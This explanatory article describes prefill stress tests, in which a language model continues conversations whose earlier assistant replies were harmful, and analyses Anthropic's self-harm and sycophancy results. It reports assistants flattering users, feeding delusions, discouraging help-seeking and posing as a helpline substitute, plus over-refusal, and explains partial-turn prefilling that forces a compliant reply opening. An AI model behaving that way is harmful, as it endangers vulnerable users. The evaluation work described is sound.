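# Prefill stress tests: can a language model recover a harmful conversation it did not start?

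## What a prefill stress test is and how it differs from a fresh conversation

A prefill stress test is a safety test for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tester gives the model a conversation that has already become harmful, with assistant replies written by the tester or another model, and checks whether the model's next reply corrects the problem. Most safety tests begin with an empty conversation, so developers learn how often a model goes wrong on its own but very little about what it does afterwards.

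That gap matters because some long conversations with chatbots end badly. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) describe "delusional spirals", in which a user's beliefs and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other over many messages. They note that hospital admissions, suicides and acts of violence have followed some of these conversations. Conversations can worsen slowly. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tracked delusion-related language turn by turn and found that it rose over extended conversations, as the model agreed with or built on what users had said earlier.

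Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tests its models this way on real conversations about self-harm. Moore and colleagues built a public test from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots.

### The transcript and who writes it

By default, a chat model remembers nothing between one reply and the next. Each time the user writes, the application resends the entire conversation, with each message labeled as the user's or the assistant's, and the model produces the next assistant message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, calls this arrangement "stateless". Applications usually put a system prompt first, which contains the developer's instructions for how the assistant should behave. Google's *Manage application history* describes how the programmer stores the history, selects the parts worth sending, and adds the new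 question and any system instructions.

The assistant's earlier messages need not come from the model that receives them. Anthropic's guide says programmers can write those messages themselves and includes an example. A plain-text reply that Claude wrote and one that a tester typed arrive in the same form, a role label followed by text. So a tester who wants to know how a model behaves after giving bad advice can write that advice under the assistant's label.

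Earlier turns affect what a model writes next. According to Anthropic's reference documentation, the company trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns, so they have learned to continue transcripts in this form. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) provides a small demonstration with an open model, LLaMA-3.1-Instruct. Some questions appeared more than once across 100 conversations, and for a noticeable share of them the model showed the behaviour under study in one conversation but not in another. This happened more often when the conversation had stayed on a single topic.

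### The procedure

The tester first chooses a conversation history. It can be a real conversation, one that two models generated, or one that a person wrote. Moore and colleagues started from a corpus of 391,562 messages, filtered it automatically for stretches that showed a harmful behaviour, then had eight team members read the candidates. They kept 589 distinct stretches, most close to 20 messages long.

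The tester next cuts the conversation right after a user message, so that the next turn is the assistant's. If the original conversation is $U_1, A_1, U_2, A_2, \ldots, U_n, A_n$, where each $U$ is a user message and each $A$ is the original assistant's reply, a tester who cuts at the end sends the model everything through $U_n$ and discards $A_n$. Moore and colleagues instead cut after every user message. Their first sample holds only $U_1$, their second holds $U_1, A_1, U_2$, and so on, so a conversation with ten user messages becomes ten tests.

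The tester then inserts the history into a request, with the role labels in place, and the model writes its reply. In Moore and colleagues' design, that reply never enters a later sample. The next sample uses the original assistant's replies instead, so a model that recovers at $U_3$ still has the original, harmful $A_3$ in its history at $U_4$.

Last, a grader scores the reply against written rules. The grader can be a person, but at this scale it is usually another model. Moore and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-5.1 rate each reply from 0 to 10 on whether it showed a given behaviour from a list of 16, then used a cutoff to turn each rating into a yes or no. The results matched human labels 77.9% of the time, so any single verdict is fairly noisy.

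### An example, and the same risk in two other tests

In an invented example, a student writes that she has slept badly since a breakup and that her friends keep asking how she is, which tires her. The assistant replies that she owes nobody an explanation and can always talk here instead. Later she mentions that she stayed home from a friend's birthday, and the assistant congratulates her on protecting her energy. Then she writes that she has muted the group chat, that these conversations are the only ones that don't feel like work, and that her sister wants to visit at the weekend. She asks for help writing a text to put her sister off. The tester ends the conversation there and gives it to the tested model, which writes the third reply even though it didn't write the first two.

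The easy continuation is to write the sister a kind, well-worded text. To recover, the model would instead ask how bad things have been, say plainly that the earlier encouragement to pull away was a mistake, and make the case for letting the sister come. Many replies fall between these two. A model might write the text and add a helpline number, or decline to write it without correcting the earlier advice. The scoring rules have to specify how to score these replies, and two sensible sets of rules could give the same model different scores.

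A single-turn test of this risk would use one message in which a student says she has muted her friends, finds a chatbot easier to talk to and wants help putting off her sister. That message contains all the warning signs, and no earlier reply has approved of any of them. Models do well on tests like this. Anthropic reported that its late-2025 models responded appropriately about 99% of the time to single messages that posed a clear risk of self-harm, so such a test can barely distinguish a good model from a better one.

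In a multi-turn test, a scripted or simulated user plays the student and the tested model writes every reply. For the tests described in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, policy experts specify the user's aims and tactics, with options for persona, situation and tone. A Claude model writes the user's messages from that specification, and a grader applies rules specific to the case. Anthropic ran 98 such cases ten times each. Other tests fix the length in advance. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models on 16 scenarios of 12 turns, each following a delusion as it grows.

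A fresh conversation may not test recovery, because a good model may never get the student into trouble. If its first reply suggests phoning one of those friends, the simulated student may go to the birthday party and never make the request about the sister. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) ran the same simulated user, a former teacher with a spiritual delusion, under two conditions, one of which added a step that assessed her beliefs. Because the simulated user reacted to each reply, the two conversations had diverged by turn 13. A prefill stress test avoids this by starting every model at the same point in the same conversation.

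| | Single-turn test | Multi-turn test | Prefill stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier assistant replies | None | The tested model's own | Another model's or the tester's |
| User's messages | One, written in advance | Scripted or simulated | Fixed by the history |
| Same history for every model | Yes, since there is none | No | Yes |
| What a failure shows | The model mishandles a risk that the user states outright | The model goes wrong, or follows the user into it | The model stays on a bad course that somebody else set |

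### Full-turn and partial-turn prefill

The student's case was a full-turn prefill, meaning the tester inserted complete replies and let the model begin a new one. In a partial-turn prefill, the tester also writes the beginning of the new reply, and the model has to continue from there. In the student's case, the tester might start the reply with "Of course, here's a gentle way to tell her".

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used both techniques on harmless questions, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. In the full-turn version, they inserted a finished answer favouring the option the model normally rejects, then had the user ask for one final answer. In the partial-turn version, they wrote roughly the first 25 words of the answer, stopping mid-sentence.

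The word "prefill" comes from the partial-turn technique, which programmers used for ordinary purposes. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide, recommends it for forcing a reply into a data format or keeping a role-play character consistent. Anthropic's current programming guide applies the word only to text in a final assistant message, but the company's safety reports call inserting whole conversations "prefilling". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reports the company's tests of that model, gives the two techniques separate names and describes the partial-turn version as more powerful. That seems right, since a model halfway through a sentence of compliance has to break off its own reply to change course.

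The distinction matters in practice because Claude models released after the 4.5 generation don't support partial-turn prefills. Anthropic's API returns an error if a request to one of these models ends with an assistant message, so any prefill test of a current Claude model through the API is a full-turn test.

### The situations it imitates

A prefill stress test can represent a conversation that has drifted, in which the assistant gave a poor reply, then a worse one, and the user now treats both as settled. In a real conversation, the tested model would have written those replies itself, but the test uses replies from another source.

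The other is a change of model. A user starts a long chat with one version, the company releases another, and the new version continues the chat. Here the inserted history matches real use, because the new model does receive replies it never wrote. Anthropic describes its self-harm test as a check on whether a newer model can recover from the replies of a less aligned predecessor. *DelusionEval* has the same structure. According to Moore and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-4o wrote 89.5% of the chatbot messages in its corpus, and newer models such as gpt-5.4 then had to continue those conversations.

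### Drift and recovery as two factors

A simple formula shows where the test fits among the others:

$$P(\text{bad outcome}) = P(\text{drift}) \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drift})\bigr)$$

Drift means the conversation goes off course, and recovery means the model brings it back. The formula assumes that a conversation that never drifts never ends badly, and it treats drift and recovery as yes-or-no events. Real conversations are messier, but the formula is accurate enough to show why one factor can't replace the other.

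Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A drifts in 2% of conversations and recovers 90% of those, while model B drifts in 0.5% and recovers 40%. Over 100,000 conversations, A drifts in 2,000 and fails to recover 200, while B drifts in 500 and fails to recover 300. A developer who measured only drift would wrongly choose B, which drifts a quarter as often. A developer who measured only recovery would correctly choose A, but partly by luck, because the models would tie if A drifted in 3% of conversations, and B would be safer if A drifted more than that.

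Clean-start tests mainly measure the first factor. Anthropic reports its multi-turn results as the share of conversations in which the model responded appropriately throughout. By that wording, a model that slips at turn three and repairs the damage at turn five fails, just like one that never repairs it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for ordinary task conversations. It observes that methods for reducing an assistant's errors do not settle how it should recover, since an error may only become apparent several turns later, when its effects have compounded.

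Inserting a history lets a tester measure recovery without waiting for the model to drift. A tester could in principle also start with fresh conversations and watch what happens after the model drifts, but it would take about 20,000 conversations to catch model B drifting 100 times. A simulated user who pushes hard would speed this up, but the drift rate would no longer resemble that of ordinary use.

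It also changes the quantity. Let $R_M(h)$ be the probability that model $M$ recovers from history $h$. The formula needs the average of $R_M(h)$ over the histories that $M$ itself produces when it drifts:

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drift}) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_M}\bigl[R_M(h)\bigr]$$

A prefill stress test estimates $\mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_T}\bigl[R_M(h)\bigr]$, where $D_T$ is the collection of histories the tester assembled. This average can be higher or lower than the average over the model's own conversations. A model's own bad conversations presumably cluster around problems it fails to detect, which would make them harder to recover from than another model's. But an older model may have gone much further wrong than the new one ever would, which makes the inserted history harder. When a new model takes over an older model's conversations, the mismatch shrinks or disappears if the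 tester samples those conversations fairly, because the relevant histories do come from another model.

### The usual explanation of why it is hard

Anthropic explains the difficulty by saying that the model reads the earlier dialogue as its own and tries to stay consistent with it, "a bit like steering a ship that's already moving". This is a hypothesis. A model could get the same low score if it were simply imitating the pattern of the text, regardless of who wrote it, or if the user's messages by that point were harder to answer well. Experiments can test both whether the model takes the inserted replies for its own and whether it continues because of a pull towards consistency. Wang and colleagues, for example, addressed the first question by asking models outright whether someone had inserted their earlier replies.

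### What a report of such a test should disclose

A recovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. Readers need to know who wrote the conversation history, where the tester cut it off, what system prompt the model had, whether it reasoned before answering, how many of its turns were scored, and who or what scored them.

The results depend on both who wrote the history and how the tester selected it. Moore and colleagues reran gpt-4o on their histories, most of which gpt-4o had helped to write. Its new replies showed delusional behaviours 50.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the replies in the original transcripts. The team expected this drop because it had picked those conversations for being harmful. Anyone who selects the worst replies and then generates new ones will see an improvement, even from the same model. A newer model's advantage over the original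 transcript therefore partly reflects the selection, and a rerun of the old model is a fairer baseline.

The cut point determines how much earlier conversation can influence the reply. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, a study of replies to delusional beliefs, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested models at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns of a long conversation, as 404 Media reported. Moore and colleagues instead changed where the history began, adding older messages before their usual excerpt. With 350 more messages, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after the user had voiced suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Two testers could therefore get different results from the same conversation if they cut it to different lengths.

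Most designs grade a single reply, so they count a model as recovered even if it returns to the harmful behavior two messages later, and as failed even if it would have changed direction on the next turn. Grading several turns would fix both errors, but someone has to write the user's next messages, and the conversations then diverge as they do in a multi-turn test.

The best figures on the effect of system prompts come from a multi-turn test. In Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, the model responded appropriately in 58% of conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, and in 78% with the one used on Anthropic's consumer site. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 12 points, but the gap is large enough that a score is hard to interpret without knowing which system prompt, if any, was used. Anthropic ran its 2025 stress tests without a system prompt to see the model's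 underlying tendencies. That is reasonable, but it means the scores describe a setup most consumers never use.

Reasoning, the text some models write for themselves before they answer, seems to matter less, at least where someone has measured it. Moore and colleagues found that a high reasoning setting lowered gpt-5.4's rate of delusional behaviours by 2.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a drop of 5.5 to a rise of 0.4. This result covers only one model on one kind of conversation. On the Claude models that still accept a partial-turn prefill, Anthropic's interface treats reasoning as off, so a difference between partial-turn and full-turn scores can reflect whether the model was reasoning.

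The grader can matter more than any of these. For the Opus 4.8 report, Anthropic replaced both the model that plays the user and the model that grades in its multi-turn tests, and warned that scores for older models might differ from those it had published. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 98% on the self-harm conversations in Anthropic's February 2026 system card. In the newer report, the same model scored 70% without a system prompt and 82% with one.

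## Real conversations about suicide and self-harm

Anthropic built one of its prefill stress tests from conversations that people really had with Claude about suicide, self-harm and other struggles with their mental health. Older Claude models had answered these users, sometimes badly. In a post on user wellbeing in December 2025, Anthropic reported how newer models did when they took over partway through. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 73% and Claude Opus 4.5 91%. (Opus models are Anthropic's large ones, Sonnet models are mid-sized and Haiku models are small.)

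At face value, the failure rate fell from 64% to 9% from one Opus generation to the next. Much of that improvement is probably real, because the gap is too large for chance to explain. The meaning of a pass is less clear, because Anthropic has published little about the conversations or the scoring rules.

### How the conversations reach the test

Users shared the conversations through the Feedback button on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, and according to Anthropic they did so anonymously. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted on the blog Key Discussions, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic may use the feedback to do research, study user behavior and train its models, but does not combine it with the user's other conversations.

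A person who rates one reply shares the whole conversation with Anthropic. In a research appendix, Anthropic describes people who submit feedback as having "opted in to provide data". ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, an entry on a site that tracks company policies, warns that users may not realize a simple thumbs rating has this effect. The policy covers research, but someone who clicked thumbs down while in distress probably didn't expect the company to replay the conversation to one new model after another. Removing names helps, but a detailed account of a crisis can still identify a person.

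The button also affects which conversations Anthropic can use. A user who got an abrupt refusal has an obvious reason to complain, but someone the chatbot gently talked out of calling a friend may have liked the reply and rated it well, or never rated it. If so, the set would contain too few of the failures that feel pleasant at the time, which a later model might also be most likely to continue.

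Anthropic then narrowed the set by topic and, it seems, by how badly the older model had behaved. Anthropic implies the second filter when it says that its separate prefill test for sycophancy differs from the self-harm test in that "we did not specifically filter for inappropriate responses".

Such a filter makes sense, because a model can't recover from a conversation that was going well. But it means Opus 4.5's 91% doesn't imply that 9% of distressed users get a bad reply. Anthropic similarly notes that the test doesn't measure how well Claude responds from the start of a conversation. The filter could also distort comparisons between models. Anthropic says only that the inserted replies came from "older Claude models". If Opus 4.1 was one of them, Anthropic would have selected some conversations partly because Opus 4.1 had failed in them, and that model's 36% would be lower than its score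 on a neutral set.

The privacy policy allows Anthropic to train on feedback, so the same pool of conversations could supply both training examples and test cases. A newer model might then score well partly because it was trained on the test conversations or similar ones. Anthropic may well keep the test conversations separate from the training data, but the main text of the post doesn't address this.

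Real conversations are still worth this trouble because people in distress change the subject, make jokes and partly take back what they just said, while a simulated user working from a written specification tends to be tidier. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for applicants to a $5 million grant program, Anthropic calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and asks researchers to check them against real usage.

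The same guidance asks for enough openness that an outsider could reproduce the results. Anthropic can't publish private conversations about suicide, so nobody else can rerun this test. But Anthropic could publish the number of conversations, where it cut them off, how many replies it graded and the full scoring rules without exposing anyone. The main text of the December post includes none of these details.

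### Scores on three kinds of test

In the same post, Anthropic reported single-turn and multi-turn results for the three models. It ran every test without a system prompt.

| Model | Single-turn test, clear risk | Multi-turn test | Prefill stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Each column reports the same test for all three models, so the scores within it can be compared fairly. The single-turn scores lie within 1.5 points of each other, while the multi-turn scores spread over 30 points and the prefill scores over 55.

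Comparing scores across a row is riskier, because the two percentages measure different things. Anthropic calls the prefill test harder, and Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored lower on it than on the multi-turn test, but Opus 4.5 scored higher. Its higher score does not show that Opus 4.5 handles a conversation that has gone wrong better than a fresh one.

In the multi-turn test, a conversation passes only if the model responds appropriately throughout. Suppose a model gives a good reply with probability $q$ each time, independently, and a conversation has five replies. It passes with probability $q^5$, so a score of 86% corresponds to

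$$q = 0.86^{1/5} \approx 0.97$$

If the prefill test grades a single reply, a model with the same 97% reliability would score 97%. By that reckoning, 91% is the worse result, even though it is the higher number. Five replies and independence are assumptions for illustration, and Anthropic doesn't specify how many replies it grades after the inserted history. The calculation shows only that the higher score doesn't necessarily come from the situation that is easier for the model.

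The users also differ. The multi-turn cases vary in severity, and in some the right reply is a clarifying question. By the time a tester cuts off a real conversation, the user may have stated the danger plainly, which makes it easier to notice. To isolate the effect of the bad replies, a tester would have to keep the user's messages fixed and compare the original history with one in which the assistant answered well.

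### The correction from 70% to 91%

The December post originally gave Opus 4.5 a prefill score of 70%. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explained that this figure came from an earlier version of Opus 4.5 and that it had corrected the post. *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025), an outside summary of the post, dates the edit to February 3, 2025. The year must be a mistake and should be 2026, since the post appeared on December 18, 2025.

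For about seven weeks, the published ranking wrongly put Opus 4.5, at 70%, just below Sonnet 4.5. The corrected figure of 91% puts it first by 18 points. The original figure also fit Anthropic's explanation that an inserted history makes it harder for a model to change direction, because all three models had scored lower on the prefill test than on the multi-turn one. With the corrected figure, only two of the three did.

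During development, a company tests many versions of a model that will all eventually carry the same name. The mistake revealed that two versions of Opus 4.5 differed by 21 points on this test, more than the corrected gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic hasn't explained what changed between them. Recovery may be unusually sensitive to late training, in which case a score from even a slightly earlier version is a poor guide to the released model. A report of such a test should therefore identify the exact version, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it stated that it ran all evaluations on the final one.

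### The February 2026 results

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 did best on the self-harm prefill test, but its lead over Opus 4.5 was within the margin of error. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 had improved on Sonnet 4.5 and performed similarly to Opus 4.6. Both reports show the scores in a chart and describe the comparison in words.

Sonnet 4.6 scored 98% on the multi-turn test and Opus 4.6 scored 82%, despite their similar results on the inserted conversations. One reason could be that scores on the prefill test are already close to the maximum. Once several models score around 90%, a tester needs a large set of conversations to tell them apart. Anthropic's guidance calls this problem "saturation" and lists it among the common faults of wellbeing tests. Harder histories or stricter scoring would make differences between models easier to detect.

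On the simplest test, the single-turn one, Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% in the December publication and 99.56% in the February one, a drop of about two thirds in its failure rate. Anthropic warns that, across its single-turn tests, older models' scores may vary between reports because of routine updates. New and old models are therefore best compared using scores from the same report.

### Sampling error

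A score based on a limited number of conversations will vary by chance. If a model passes a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent conversations, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Anthropic hasn't published $n$ for its self-harm tests. For the multi-turn test, however, it published margins, and the formula can run backwards. Opus 4.6 scored 82% with a margin of 11 points, which gives

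$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.82 \times 0.18}{0.11^2} \approx 47$$

Anthropic rounded the margin of error, so it is consistent with any number of conversations from 43 to 51. The most likely number is 50. The multi-turn scores in the two February reports are 78%, 82%, 86%, 90% and 98%, which are all even, as they would have to be if each of 50 conversations counted for 2 percentage points. A version of the formula adjusted for small samples also reproduces all five published margins with 50 conversations.

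This is an inference about the multi-turn test alone. If it is right, the conversations probably came from only five test cases, since Anthropic runs each case ten times. Ten conversations that follow the same specification are likely to resemble each other, so they carry less information than ten unrelated ones. If all ten runs of a case always passed or failed together, there would be only five independent results, and the margin of error at 82% would be about 34 points instead of 11. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests.

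The prefill test uses different material and could be quite different in size. The table applies the formula to the December scores for three invented sizes.

| Prefill score | Margin with 50 conversations | With 100 | With 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, 36% | ±13 points | ±9 points | ±5 points |
| Sonnet 4.5, 73% | ±12 points | ±9 points | ±4 points |
| Opus 4.5, 91% | ±8 points | ±6 points | ±3 points |

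The gap between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 would exceed chance with as few as 20 conversations. The gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 would exceed it with about 34, if the two sets of results are treated as independent. Anthropic may have used fewer. If it gave one verdict per conversation, all four figures it has published for these models, including the withdrawn 70%, could have come from a set of just 33.

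A better way to compare two models on inserted histories is to give both the same conversations and count the cases in which one recovered and the other didn't. If Opus 4.6 recovered in every conversation where Opus 4.5 did, plus six more, that would be decent evidence of improvement even in a small set, but comparing the models' overlapping margins of error would hide it. Multi-turn tests don't allow this pairing because the conversations diverge after the first reply. Anthropic could report the paired counts without revealing anything about the users.

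### What counts as recovery

In its February reports, Anthropic defines the prefill score as the share of conversations in which the model "appropriately course corrected its responses". The company's other documents give some idea of what "appropriately" means. According to its protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic trains Claude to respond with empathy, refer users to trained people such as counselors, and encourage them to connect with people they trust. Under the protocol, Claude should also remain supportive, on the grounds that reducing isolation and making people feel heard help stabilize a crisis. Grading in the multi-turn tests covers whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing.

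Those standards leave plenty of room for disagreement about a particular reply. In an invented example, a man writes late at night that he has been thinking about dying again. He says he once called a helpline and found it awkward. The assistant replies that helpline staff often work from a script and that he can talk to it instead. He says this is a relief, because he isn't planning to tell anyone else, and asks it to keep him company until he falls asleep. The model being tested then writes the assistant's next reply.

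If the model only keeps him company, it continues the harmful conversation, but if it gives him a phone number and ends the conversation, it leaves him alone at a dangerous moment. In a good reply, the model would ask directly whether he is thinking of killing himself tonight, take back the remark about helplines, give him a number, ask who could be with him, and make clear that it's still willing to talk.

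The difficult case is a warm reply that includes a helpline number but never corrects the earlier claim that the assistant can replace a helpline. The user is left with the belief that made him unlikely to call. This reply would pass a rubric that checks for a crisis referral but fail one that requires the model to undo the earlier harm. Anthropic's definition doesn't settle which rubric is right.

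Ending the conversation is an example of a second kind of failure, over-refusal, in which a model refuses or hedges when it should help. In its guidance, Anthropic asks researchers to measure over-refusal alongside harmful replies, because a test that penalizes only harm rewards a model for being too cautious. The company's single-turn tests measure it with a separate set of harmless requests about topics such as suicide prevention research. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of these requests in the December results.

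The published prefill score combines all dimensions into one number. Opus 4.5's 9% could be all dangerous replies or all cold ones, which would need opposite fixes. Anthropic's own guidance is to score each dimension separately as pass or fail.

If a test uses only conversations that went wrong, a model that interrupts every sad conversation with a crisis number may score very well. Testers could catch this by also including harmless conversations in which a user is grieving, the earlier replies were sensible and no change of direction is needed. A model that abruptly switched to crisis mode in these would fail. Anthropic's post and February reports include no prefill results for such conversations.

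### What expert reviewers found

Sonnet 4.6 scored 98% on the multi-turn test, 20 points above Sonnet 4.5, and also improved on the prefill test. But before its release, Anthropic's in-house experts read transcripts and found new problems that the automated grading criteria did not cover.

In multi-turn conversations with users in crisis, Sonnet 4.6 sometimes referred them to crisis services late or not at all, and it suggested itself as an alternative to a helpline. It sometimes asked for clinically unnecessary details about self-harm injuries, and it affirmed users' fears about seeking help from crisis services. The last two behaviors could easily be mistaken for concern and empathy.

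A model's score can rise while one of its habits gets worse, because an automated grader checks only for the things somebody thought to write down. Problems with timing are especially easy to miss. A rubric might require only that the model provide crisis resources at some point in the conversation, so a model that waits until its fifth reply would pass.

The experts had found similar weaknesses in Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the model tended to suggest replacing one method of self-harm with a supposedly safer one, a practice that clinicians dispute and that lacks evidence of reducing the urge. It also gave users inaccurate information about helpline confidentiality. In conversations about eating disorders, it frequently referred people to the National Eating Disorders Association's helpline, which has been disconnected since 2023. An automated grader that only checks whether a reply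 includes a helpline would count these referrals as successes unless it had information that the line was disconnected.

Reviewers also noticed improvements that a pass rate doesn't measure. Compared with Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 gave shorter and more direct advice about getting help, which Anthropic considers valuable when a user feels overwhelmed. It also offered resources beyond national crisis lines.

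This evidence also has weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts the experts read or how often each problem occurred, and its reviewers are employees. Its account of Sonnet 4.6's crisis failures concerns multi-turn conversations, so their frequency after an inserted history is unknown. The obvious remedy is to have experts and the automated grader score the same replies and publish how often they agree. Anthropic asks outside researchers to do this, but its February reports don't include an agreement rate for the self-harm tests.

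### Stricter graders and the later models

Anthropic later changed the multi-turn grading. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the appendix to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview system card* (April 2026), reports that the updated graders check for crisis referrals and for the concerns about the AI's role that the Sonnet 4.6 report had raised. On the multi-turn test for suicide and self-harm, the summary lists scores of 94% for Mythos Preview and 64% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had scored 82% in February.

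The 64% figure is secondhand, and the new grading may not explain the whole drop. According to *Section 8*, Anthropic also separated suicide and self-harm from disordered eating in its standard evaluations, which could have changed the mix of cases. Chance may also have contributed, because with 50 conversations in each test, the 18-point drop from 82% to 64% is only slightly larger than the margin of error of about 17 points.

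Sonnet 4.6's later drop from 98% to 70% is stronger evidence, because it is too large to be due to chance at that sample size. The change of simulated user may explain part of the drop. Still, this was the model in which experts had seen problems that the old criteria missed.

The February prefill scores predate these changes. If the grader for that test had the same blind spots, the 91% for Opus 4.5 is too high, as are the similar results for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The drop in the multi-turn scores doesn't show by how much, since the conversations and rules differ. Anthropic could find out without rerunning the models, by having a new grader score the same conversation histories and saved replies. Any change in the results would then come from the grading alone.

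Anthropic has repeatedly used the system prompt to fix problems it finds in its newer models. For Sonnet 4.6, it added instructions to offer crisis resources without delay, to avoid echoing a user's feelings in ways that could amplify them, and to avoid validating a reluctance to seek professional help. After further testing, it judged that the undesired behaviors had dropped to about the level of Sonnet 4.5. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic again noted some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Updates to the Claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with these regressions and with the problems it found in child safety, and Anthropic said it was working to address both in training for future models.

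According to the reports on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the consumer site's safety instructions also improved how both models handled harmful requests in general.

A prefill score from a test without a system prompt therefore describes the model that outside developers get through Anthropic's API, without the consumer site's safeguards unless developers add their own. Claude.ai adds Anthropic's system prompt and a separate classifier that displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a conversation about suicide or self-harm. Anthropic advises researchers against testing through the API if they want to measure risk in a consumer chatbot. The inserted conversations came from the consumer site, so a test with its current system prompt would be closer to what happens when one of those users returns to an old chat and a newer model answers.

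## Conversations in which the assistant has been flattering or feeding a delusion

In the same December 2025 post, Anthropic reported a second prefill test, for sycophancy. The models continued a broad set of older conversations in which Claude might have told users what they wanted to hear. Claude Opus 4.5 course-corrected appropriately in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Opus 4.5 scored 91% on the self-harm conversations.

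All three models had done very well on a clean-start test of the same fault, Anthropic's automated audit, in which one Claude model acts out a worrying scenario with the tested model over dozens of exchanges and another model grades the transcript. The three models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusion, where lower is better. On the sycophancy part of Petri, the public version of the audit, they also beat the other leading models that Anthropic tried in November 2025.

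The audit scores are relative, so they don't measure how often any of these models flattered a user. Anthropic gives no prefill score for Opus 4.1, so it's unclear whether 10% was an improvement. It also doesn't give the number of conversations. A set of 200 would produce all three percentages exactly. At that size, Haiku 4.5's lead would be far too large to be due to chance, while the gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 would be of borderline statistical significance.

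### Avoiding flattery and taking it back

The difference between drift and recovery explains part of the contrast. A model that almost never starts flattering could still be bad at stopping once someone else has started.

The same reply can also pass one test and fail the other. In an invented example, a woman shows the assistant the first chapter of her novel, and it says the chapter is ready for publishers. She says she might leave her job to finish the book, and it tells her to trust her instincts. Then she asks how to format the manuscript. If the model only explains margins and line spacing, a grader looking for sycophancy would find none in that reply, but a grader looking for a change of course would fail it, because the woman still believes the chapter is ready and may still resign.

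Moore and colleagues found a model with this profile in their test on real delusional conversations. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had the lowest rate of sycophantic behaviors of any model they tested, at 9.9%. But it also had the lowest rate of discouraging harm in conversations where the user had expressed suicidal or violent intent, doing so in only 5.0% of its replies.

### Anthropic's explanation

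Anthropic attributes the prefill scores to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. When training Haiku 4.5, it emphasized pushback, or readiness to disagree with the user, but found in testing that this could feel excessive. It then reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks this likely explains that model's lower score.

This explanation fits the order of the scores, and Anthropic knows how it trained the models. But it rests on three models that also differ in size and probably in much else. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one model, varying only how much the training rewards disagreement, and give both the same histories. The explanation also doesn't account for the general level of the scores. Even Haiku 4.5, the model that pushed back too much for some users, failed to correct 63% of the conversations.

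### How many conversations needed correcting

Many of those conversations may have contained nothing to correct, since Anthropic hadn't filtered this set for bad replies. If an older Claude model had given honest feedback on a cover letter, a newer one had no reason to change direction.

Let $c$ be the share of conversations that needed correcting and $r$ the share of those that the model corrected. Let $f$ be the share of the remaining conversations that the grader counted as corrected anyway. The published score is then

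$$S = c\,r + (1-c)\,f$$

Anthropic reports only $S$. Suppose that 40% of the conversations needed correcting (an invented figure) and that only those could count as recovered, so $f = 0$. Opus 4.5's 10% would then mean that it corrected $0.10/0.40 = 25\%$ of the conversations that needed it, and Haiku 4.5's 37% would mean that it corrected 92.5% of them. The table repeats the calculation for other invented shares.

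| Share that needed correcting | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 16.5% | 37% |
| 60% | 17% | 28% | 62% |
| 40% | 25% | 41% | 92.5% |
| 25% | 40% | 66% | Impossible (148%) |

The denominator could therefore explain most of Haiku 4.5's apparent failures, but it explains much less of Opus 4.5's low score. If $f = 0$, at least 37% of the conversations must have needed correcting, or Haiku 4.5 couldn't have reached its score. Opus 4.5, tested on the same conversations, therefore corrected at most $10/37$, or 27%, of the ones that needed it. Haiku 4.5's rate is 3.7 times Opus 4.5's, whatever share of the conversations needed correcting.

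That ranking depends on the assumption that the grader never gave credit for a needless correction. Suppose instead that only 20% of the conversations needed correcting, and that Opus 4.5 corrected half of those and didn't object in any of the rest. It would score 10%. Haiku 4.5 might correct 80% of the conversations that needed it, for 16 points, and get its other 21 points by objecting in about a quarter of the conversations that were fine. Haiku 4.5 would still be better at recovery, but more than half its score would come from the excessive pushback that Anthropic noticed in testing. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which reading is correct.

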